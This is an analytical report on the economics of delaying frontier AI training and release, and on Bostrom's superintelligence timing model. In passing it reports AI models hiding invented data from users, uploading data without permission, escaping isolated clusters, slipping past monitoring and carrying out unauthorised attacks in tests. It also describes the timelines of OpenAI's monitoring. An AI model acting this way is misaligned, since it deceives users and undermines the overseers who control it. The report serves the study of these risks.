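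Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt.

Two other delays involved finished models. Anthropic held back the general release of some new models until it had better filters against misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of another. An analyst should separate release delays from pretraining delays, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a release delay too. Postponing a release keeps users from a model that already exists, whereas a pretraining delay doesn't affect them until the next model arrives late.

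### Harm before release

The Hugging Face attack shows one way training and testing can do harm. OpenAI has since reported six milder cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission, and another that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI cautioned that the cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

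A thief could steal an unreleased model's parameters. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a thief could also take a company's training methods and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never built one. And a company that uses a faulty model to write training data or grade answers may pass the fault on to the next model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise warns that risks are now emerging during development.

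The decision tree therefore needs chance events between the decision to train and the decision to release. Even a developer that is certain to withhold a dangerous model should include them, because withholding the model won't undo a theft or the damage to a hacked company.

### The options in a training choice

| Option | Main cost | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed as planned | Exposure to any fault that is present | How the full-size model behaves, possibly from an accident |
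| Run a smaller version first | Time and some computing | How behaviour changes with scale, if small runs predict large ones |
| Isolate the computing cluster | Engineering work, and tasks that need the internet | Whether the model can break out |
| Add monitoring | Extra computing and some false alarms | What the model tries to do |
| Delay | Later benefits and a smaller lead over rivals | Whatever the staff find out in the meantime |
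| Cancel | The whole remaining benefit of the run | Nothing more about that model |

A developer can combine these options, as OpenAI did in August when it isolated its clusters, added monitoring and trained smaller models while it delayed the largest run.

OpenAI's monitoring has the clearest drawback of the options, because a model could keep acting for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

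The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model rather than update its parameters. If a training run uses $1 billion of monitored inference, monitoring adds about $200 million. Applying the 20% to the whole training budget would overstate the cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

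### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

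The guidelines, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and by a Chinese technology site in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, would require a developer to:

- check tasks and grading so that training doesn't reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested
- use partly trained versions of the model to attack the systems that contain it, then repair the gaps
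- monitor the run live, and pause it automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time
- keep records that nobody can alter, and trace any other use of a misaligned model's output
- have several senior managers review the case, each with the power to veto the run

The guidelines cover RL but not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

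Like a veto between companies, a veto for each manager makes a dangerous run less likely to go ahead but a safe one more likely to be blocked. Suppose three managers judge independently. If each misses a real danger 30% of the time, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If each wrongly objects to a safe run 10% of the time, at least one will object 27% of the time.

Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would then have to rely on ad hoc judgment under pressure to continue, and a company could keep taking the same risks with their approval. This is a strong objection to using a safety case as the only control on training, but writing one still makes a company list its assumptions, which the analyst needs to estimate the risk.

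### Who pays for a delay

Suppose a delay in training postpones a model's release by six weeks. Users lose the value they would have gotten from the model beyond its price, and the company loses profit. Software maintainers find fewer flaws, and some scientific results come later. The company may also lose part of its lead. The table lists invented values for these losses in billions of dollars. The last column shows the losses if rivals' models provide 80% of the same benefits.

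| Forgone benefit | Company | Everyone, without rivals | Everyone, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' gains above the price | 0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Profit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Defensive uses | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Scientific results | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Competitive lead | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The table uses profit rather than revenue because most revenue either covers costs or is money users would otherwise have kept. Adding revenue to the full value users get from the model would count the same benefit twice. The public columns give no value to a company's lead because one company's loss is another's gain, but this is wrong if it matters who leads. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it does, because other companies are more likely to copy responsible practices from the leader.

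Anthropic's statements suggest that it takes the loss of some of its lead seriously. In October, Amodei said that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by the technology blog techtrenches.dev. The public's loss was smaller in at least one respect, because Glasswing partners were using Mythos to repair software from April.

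According to the same blog, Anthropic disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. It warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every possible harm to its business, so the warning is better evidence that the harm is real than that it is large. Anthropic kept releasing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it probably lost few sales that autumn because of the pretraining delay.

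A rival's chatbot may suit most users almost as well as the delayed model would, but a scientist may need an ability that only the delayed model has. Defensive uses also depend on timing. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. If that window lasts six months and the delay doesn't change when attackers get similar tools, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it.

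### Calculating the value of information

A delay is worth its cost only if the developer learns something that changes what it does. Suppose a training run would be worth $20 billion. If the system has a hidden fault, such as a gap in the cluster's isolation, the run would also cause a loss of $100 billion. Waiting costs $2 billion and gives engineers a 60% chance of finding the fault if it exists. If the probability of a fault is p, waiting beats proceeding when

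0.6 × p × $100 billion > $2 billion

so p must exceed about 3.3%. The table gives each option's expected value in billions of dollars.

| Probability of a fault | Proceed now | Wait, then proceed | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 3.3% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 30% | −10.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth $4 billion more than proceeding at 10% and $16 billion more at 30%. But at 30%, having the option to wait adds only $6 billion, because a developer that couldn't wait would cancel the run and avoid the loss.

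The calculation assumes that engineers can repair any fault they find at no further cost, that they never raise a false alarm, and that an undetected fault does the full $100 billion of damage. It also assumes that the delay has no effect on other risks and that the decision-maker counts a loss twice as large as twice as bad. Some of these assumptions matter little. For example, if engineers wrongly suspect a fault in 10% of fault-free systems and each false alarm costs another $2 billion, the threshold rises only to 3.7%.

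The chance of finding the fault matters much more. If it is 10% instead of 60%, waiting beats proceeding only when p, the probability of a fault, is above 20%. Above that level, canceling the run is better still, so waiting is never the best of the three options.

Other safeguards also reduce the benefit of a delay. Suppose monitoring costs $0.2 billion and halves the damage from any fault. It is worth adding if p is above 0.4%. With monitoring, a fault would cause only $50 billion in damage, so waiting is worthwhile only if p is above 6.7%. If the probability of a fault is 5%, the developer should add monitoring and start on time.

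The thresholds also depend on who decides. If the company would bear only $20 billion of the $100 billion loss, its owners gain from the $2 billion delay only if a fault is more than 16.7% likely. For the public, which loses $0.8 billion from the delay when rivals supply most of the benefits, the threshold is 1.3%. Between those two probabilities, the owners would prefer to proceed and the public would prefer them to wait. This assumes that the fault is specific to the company's run. If customers moved to a rival that took less care, the public would gain less from the delay.

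### Competition and compulsory delays

The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models how rivalry shortens development. Two companies improve their models over time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. Each would like to wait but fears that the other will release first.

In Qi's numerical example, quality after t years is 1 − e^(−γt), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off. If γ is 1 and the discount rate is 10% a year, a company with no rival would release after about 29 months, at 91% of maximum quality. If there are two rivals and the first to release gets 60% of the market, they would release after less than nine months, at 51%.

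Qi also finds that a compulsory wait before release can make things worse. If a company has to stop improving its model when it announces that the model is ready, it will announce earlier to keep its place in the race. With a three-month wait in the example, the models still come out after nearly nine months, but their quality is only 37%.

The result depends on freezing the model during the wait, but OpenAI made repairs during its pauses. Qi also assumes that more development always makes a model safer. That assumption fits fixing a faulty product better than training a model that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. A legislator could avoid the problem by letting developers fix safety faults during a compulsory wait.

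### Irreversible steps and slow adoption

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that comparing expected costs and benefits as if the choice were now or never makes development look too attractive. Waiting keeps both choices open, which is valuable if people will learn more in the meantime.

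Suppose that starting a project now has an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 20% chance of losing $30 billion. The expected value is $2 billion, so starting is better than never starting. Waiting a year reduces the gain to $9 billion but reveals which case is true. The developer can then go ahead only in the good case, so the expected value is 0.8 × $9 billion, or $7.2 billion. If the wait revealed nothing, starting a year later would be worth $1.2 billion. Arrow and Fisher's successors call the $6 billion difference quasi-option value.

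The argument for waiting depends on the loss being irreversible. If the developer could start now, discover the problem and stop after losing only $1 billion, starting would be worth $7.8 billion and there would be no reason to wait. A company can stop a training run at any time but can't recall stolen parameters, so Anthropic's wish to secure its parameters before they exist fits the argument well. The argument is weaker if only training can reveal the problem, because the developer would then learn more from a small run than from a delay. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients before a treatment arrives.

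Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), where a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Society doesn't know at first whether the technology is dangerous, and becomes more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology. The best policy is usually to adopt the new one slowly at first and faster later, starting where a disaster would do less harm relative to the benefits. Companies adopt it too quickly if they don't bear all the damage. If the possible damage is large and grows with productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because more is at stake if it turns out to be dangerous.

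Anthropic's 14-day rule resembles this kind of selective adoption, since it allows a new model to help with safety research before it helps build more capable models. But two weeks without an accident is very little evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and that such a fault has a 50% chance of showing up within a year. The probability of a fault is still 9.8% after 14 days without an accident and 8.6% after 90, so the wait has to include tests designed to expose the fault.

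### How much the delays taught

OpenAI's experience suggests that active testing can find a lot in a short time but still miss things. In August it attacked and strengthened its own research systems, yet a model got out through a configuration error in September. A second round of attacks then found several more routes to the internet. Some of these may have appeared after the August tests, but it would be optimistic to assume the second round found everything.

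The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

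The probability of detection also depends on whether testers know what to look for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. If each test is independent, five tests would have less than a 2% chance of missing a fault that common. But a 60% chance of detection could be far too high for a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, or for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

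### Verifying a delay

techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The blog nevertheless believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

A delay that nobody can verify may still make Anthropic's own training safer, so the value-of-information calculation doesn't change. But it gives rivals little reason to slow down. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can sustain cooperation only when companies can observe each other and detect cheating, so the analyst shouldn't count rivals' restraint as a benefit of such a delay.

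Outside evaluators could help confirm when a training run started. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with "employee-like access". The AI blog thezvi argues that developers have not given evaluators everything that phrase implies, partly to protect trade secrets. But confirming a start date would require much less access than judging whether the run is safe.

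### Six weeks or a full pause

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues during it. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Keeping the 14-day rule while AI is rapidly automating its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would delay it by about two months.

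These estimates don't necessarily conflict with Amodei's, because a company can lose ground to a rival even if the technology arrives at about the same time. They also affect the cost of waiting. If a six-week wait postpones the public benefits by only three days, the $4 billion loss in the table without rivals falls to about $0.3 billion. The delay would then be a cheap way to inspect a training run, though it would do little to slow AI down.

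Lifland wants much more than an inspection. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His first reason is a stronger argument against a pause by one country than against an agreement that includes China. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, and notes that he doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible.

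Fear of rivals also explains why Anthropic changed its earlier policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. That claim is too strong when the faults are in a company's own systems, because a delay can prevent a theft or an escape even if no rival delays too.

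Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. To value that option, an analyst would need to know which results would make the company wait longer and how likely those results are. If the company would start training in January regardless of the results, the extra tests would have no value for that decision.

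## Time preference in Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

The training delays of 2026 lasted weeks. Waiting years for more capable AI would have a much larger drawback, because people would die before its benefits arrived. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on extinction risks, weighs those deaths against the risk of catastrophe in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks which launch date for superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people, would be best for people alive today.

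### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, so life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

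(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The result depends on several strong assumptions: every survivor gets the new medicine, nobody could develop it without superintelligence, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as one next year, and people not yet born don't count. If the medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom told a reader that the calculation is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under these assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

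### Three reasons to give later benefits less weight

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. A second reason to value later benefits less applies to money. If people will be richer in the future, an extra dollar will do them less good. The hazard rate gives a third reason, because people may die before they can enjoy a benefit.

Economists often add the first two to get a discount rate for money. With pure time preference of 1% a year, income growth of 2% and a utility curvature of 2, the rate is 1% + 2 × 2%, or 5%. But four of those five points come from rising incomes, and having more money doesn't make a year of healthy life less valuable. Discounting life-years at 5% is therefore a mistake unless the analyst has a 5% pure time preference. If her model already has a curved utility function for income, discounting that utility at 5% counts income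 growth twice.

With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). Pure time preference at a constant rate r multiplies the value of a benefit by e^(−rt). So a benefit t years from now has the weight

e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(r+h)t)

For example, suppose r is 3% and h is 2.5%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. A benefit in 20 years then has a weight of 0.55 × 0.61, or about 0.33.

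The right hazard rate depends on who will receive the benefit. If only people alive today count, it is their death rate. If the benefit is a cure that anyone alive in 20 years can use, only the risk that humanity won't survive until then matters. If that risk is 0.1% a year and there is no time preference, the cure gets about 98% of the weight it would have if it were available today.

Pure time preference changes Bostrom's go/no-go result a lot. The table applies his formulas at four rates of time preference. It gives remaining life in discounted years, so a year far in the future counts as a fraction of a year.

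| Pure time preference | Remaining life without launch | Remaining life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking | The same, if life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 66% |

Critics have called the 1,400-year life expectancy arbitrary. At a 3% annual discount rate, the choice hardly matters, because even assuming immortality would raise the cutoff only from 44.2% to 45.5%. Without time preference, assuming immortality would raise the cutoff to 100%.

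### When to wait another year

In the next version of the model, society can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the probability that a launch today would fail, s the rate at which research reduces p, and V the value of a successful launch to someone who lives to see it, in discounted life-years. It is worth waiting a little longer as long as

s × p × V > (h + r) × (1 − p) × V − 1

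The left side is the yearly fall in catastrophe risk multiplied by the value of success. The right side is the yearly loss from deaths and postponed benefits, minus the value of the year of ordinary life people enjoy while they wait.

Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year, and there is no time preference. At first, the lower risk adds about 29 life-years per person for each year of waiting. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, before the launch, and so loses 28 life-years on average, or 27 after subtracting the year of ordinary life gained by waiting. Waiting is therefore slightly better. After about eight months, the risk is down to 18.6%, the gain and loss from waiting are equal, and society should launch.

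In general, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to

p* = (h − m) / (h + r + s)

where m is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. If the risk is already below p*, society should launch immediately. A higher r lowers p*, so time preference delays the launch. It shrinks the value of living for centuries but has little effect on the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would also destroy. At 3%, society should wait 2.6 years in the example, until the risk is 15.1%.

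The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The third, fourth and fifth columns each add an assumption to the column before.

| Risk today and its yearly fall | Life-years only | 3% time preference | Life after launch twice as good | Aversion to risk | Risk at launch, with all assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | None | None | None | None | 5.0% |
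| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |

For a given level of risk, society should wait longest when safety research makes fairly slow progress, because fast progress soon completes the work and waiting achieves little when there is almost no progress. One of Bostrom's published values seems to be a mistake. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years without time preference, but his formula gives about 31.

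A bigger problem is the constant death rate of 2.5%. It gives the right average remaining life but greatly overstates how many people die soon. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, p* falls from 18.6% to about 6% when there is no time preference and the risk falls by a tenth each year. The best wait in the 20% example then rises from eight months to roughly ten years, even allowing for the higher death rate as today's population ages. So Bostrom's short waits depend partly on a simplification that overstates the harm of waiting.

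### Better lives, risk aversion and the worse off

If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, the best waits are shorter because waiting delays that improvement. Time preference can then favour an earlier launch, so an analyst can't assume that a higher discount rate always favours caution. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.2 years without time preference and 6.7 years with a discount rate of 3%.

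Bostrom then assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, so a person would refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining years and dying at once. This modestly lengthens most of the waits. His curvature of 0.26 comes from studies of how people value extra years of life, so it isn't comparable with the 2 or 3 that Jones prefers for income.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the version without time preference, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with a life expectancy of 10 years should want to launch once the risk is below 48%, while someone with a life expectancy of 60 years should wait until it is below 13%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would therefore bring the best date forward, though he doesn't calculate by how much.

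The opposite conclusion follows if a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and old people would have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue extra years in old age mainly because they expect poor health and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

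In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launch. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario with 3% time preference, the system is ready in five years and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause is 1.3 years. OpenAI found faults quickly when it attacked its own research systems, but the rates of progress in this version are still assumptions.

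### Background risk that AI might reduce

Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that superintelligence might help prevent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk, which builds up every year, against the one-off risk of launching. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) If the background risk is b a year and a successful launch would end it, humanity's chance of surviving both is e^(−bt) × (1 − p). The best time to launch is when the risk p has fallen to

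p* = b / (b + s)

If background risk is 0.1% a year, p* is about 0.9% when launch risk falls by 10% a year and 4.7% when it falls by only 2% a year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

People who care only about their own survival would accept a higher launch risk, because they also face a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. In the first case, they would launch when the risk fell to about 20%. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a new technique cuts the launch risk from 40% to 19%, a selfish developer that would have waited may launch immediately, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk is below 1%.

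The forum essay *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives a simpler rule, which is that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. But the size of the AI risk matters less than how fast it is falling. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting a year raises total risk if the AI risk is 20% and falls by only 0.05 percentage points a year, but clearly lowers it if the AI risk is 2% and will halve within the year.

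In either model, the analyst should count only the background risk that superintelligence would remove. She should also allow for the possibility that AI could make waiting more dangerous. Bostrom expects that if death rates change suddenly around the time AGI becomes possible, they will probably rise, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons.

### People not yet born

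Counting future generations changes the best launch time far more than most of Bostrom's other adjustments do. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. With no time preference and only people now alive counted, the best wait is 9.4 years. With the same AI risk, the best wait is about 38 years if the aim is for humanity to survive as long as possible and background risk is 0.1% a year.

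Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticises Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!* for leaving out future generations, especially since Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Häggström thinks the restriction lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them as mere consequences of an assumption. Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it may be one part of a sensible moral view and is worth studying separately. Studying a perspective separately is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom's abstract states the restriction. But his comparison of launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die is misleading, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind.

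Häggström also objects that people's preferences go beyond their own wellbeing. Bostrom argues that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents may roughly cancel out. But he considers only concern for people already alive, and many people also want humanity to continue after they die.

Even limited concern for later generations can delay the best launch date considerably. One online reader proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Giving up 10% of life expectancy extends the wait to about 22 years and halves the risk to 16%.

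Some of Bostrom's defenders reply that voters and governments do little for distant generations, so his assumption that those generations get no weight is closer to how people behave than counting everyone equally. That may be true, but people who give later generations less weight than themselves may still give them some.

Häggström's other main objection is that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. An expected-utility calculation can't replace that agreement, because it treats a risk people have accepted the same as one imposed on them. Anyone who thinks consent is necessary should rule out launch dates that lack it before comparing the rest.

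Other critics argue that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 0.07% before launch. In one scenario with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if time preference is also reduced from 3% to 1.5%. He doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is, and an analyst would need that estimate to choose a single best date.

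### Thorstad's argument about continuing risk

Even without time preference, a high hazard rate makes the far future less valuable, because humanity is less likely to survive to enjoy it. In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing extinction risk in this century is worth much less if the risk stays high in every later one. His argument challenges people who think extinction is likely, who often say that reducing the risk now is enormously valuable.

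Suppose that every century humanity survives is equally valuable. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of future centuries is (1 − r)/r. When r is 20%, the expected number is four. Halving the risk for this century alone raises it to 4.5, because the later risks remain. When r is 1%, the expected number is 99, and halving this century's risk raises it to 99.5. Both reductions add half a century, but the first requires cutting the risk by ten percentage points and the second by only half a point. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century in either case.

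The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving this century's risk adds 100 expected centuries. Thorstad's argument therefore doesn't weaken the case for avoiding a failed launch for someone who believes that a successful superintelligence would keep humanity safe afterwards. But the value of avoiding failure then depends on a forecast of the risk over many centuries, and there is almost no evidence on which to base one.

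A release analysis that counts later generations has the same problem. With a constant catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. At 1%, it can expect only 100. If every year is equally valuable, the loss from a catastrophe today is ten times larger at the lower risk, and the break-even probability is ten times lower.

### What discounting changes in a delay of weeks

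Discounting by itself has very little effect over six weeks. In the earlier example of a release with $2 billion in benefits, postponing all of them by six weeks costs about $7 million at a 3% discount rate and $23 million at 10%. At 3%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least one in 1.4 million.

But a delay usually loses some benefits permanently. If a better model will replace this one after a year, releasing it six weeks late loses almost an eighth of its useful life, or about $230 million. That is more than 30 times the cost of postponing the benefits at a 3% discount rate, and to justify it the delay has to lower the risk by one in 43,000. So for a delay of weeks, the analyst should work out which benefits people would lose permanently, and not worry much about the discount rate.

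The discount rate can still matter if the harm is far in the future, because discounting that harm raises the break-even probability, as in this report's first example. That could change whether the company should release the model at all, even though the discount rate barely changes the value lost by waiting six weeks.

Even a six-week delay would mean about seven million more deaths if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived. For people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the extinction risk by about 0.09 percentage points. But when one company delays one model, superintelligence may arrive only slightly later. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's delay set dangerous capabilities back by two to three days. If the benefits of superintelligence came late by the same amount, lowering the extinction risk by about one in 19,000 would be enough. The required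 reduction is probably even smaller, because no technology would stop all deaths on its first day.

One short delay can also lead to another. Bostrom points out that people often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future. Someone who hesitates to enter cold water behaves as if her discount rate were about 50% a minute. Decision-makers with similar preferences could postpone a launch every time the date arrived, even though they had sincerely planned to go ahead. A developer can guard against this by deciding before the delay starts which test results would end it and which would extend it.

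## Choosing without reliable probabilities, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking functions restricted, and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It explained both decisions with test results and thresholds, and doesn't seem to have published a probability of catastrophe for either model. Anyone who wants to check the decisions needs a decision method that works without one.

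### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with limits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI applied its August controls to Astra because it could not yet rule out that the model met this definition. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet it. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

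OpenAI launched Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying users and developers would follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced security functions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and public agencies from fixing their own security flaws.

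Much of OpenAI's evidence compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first four rows below come from OpenAI's September announcement and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people install.

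| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests for forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% | Prompts designed to get past refusals |
| Attacks planted targets instead of doing its task | 56% | None | Hardest hacking tasks, safeguards off |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Office tasks, mostly low stakes, outside safeguards off |
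| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | 8.0% | 3.0% | Deliberately ambiguous tasks, with rules on when to ask permission |
| Completes an unauthorised supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | AISI simulation, hacking filters off |

Even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, a patient attacker could succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and in normal use separate filters check requests too. The system card describes a set of prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier OpenAI models. If the 91.5% comes from that set, part of Astra's lead over Sol reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts.

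OpenAI built the planted-target test after the Hugging Face attack. Astra left the targets alone even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems. OpenAI warns that the test covers just two planted services in one unusual kind of contest, so a rate of zero is weak evidence about other tasks. OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits on 9 September, six days after the release.

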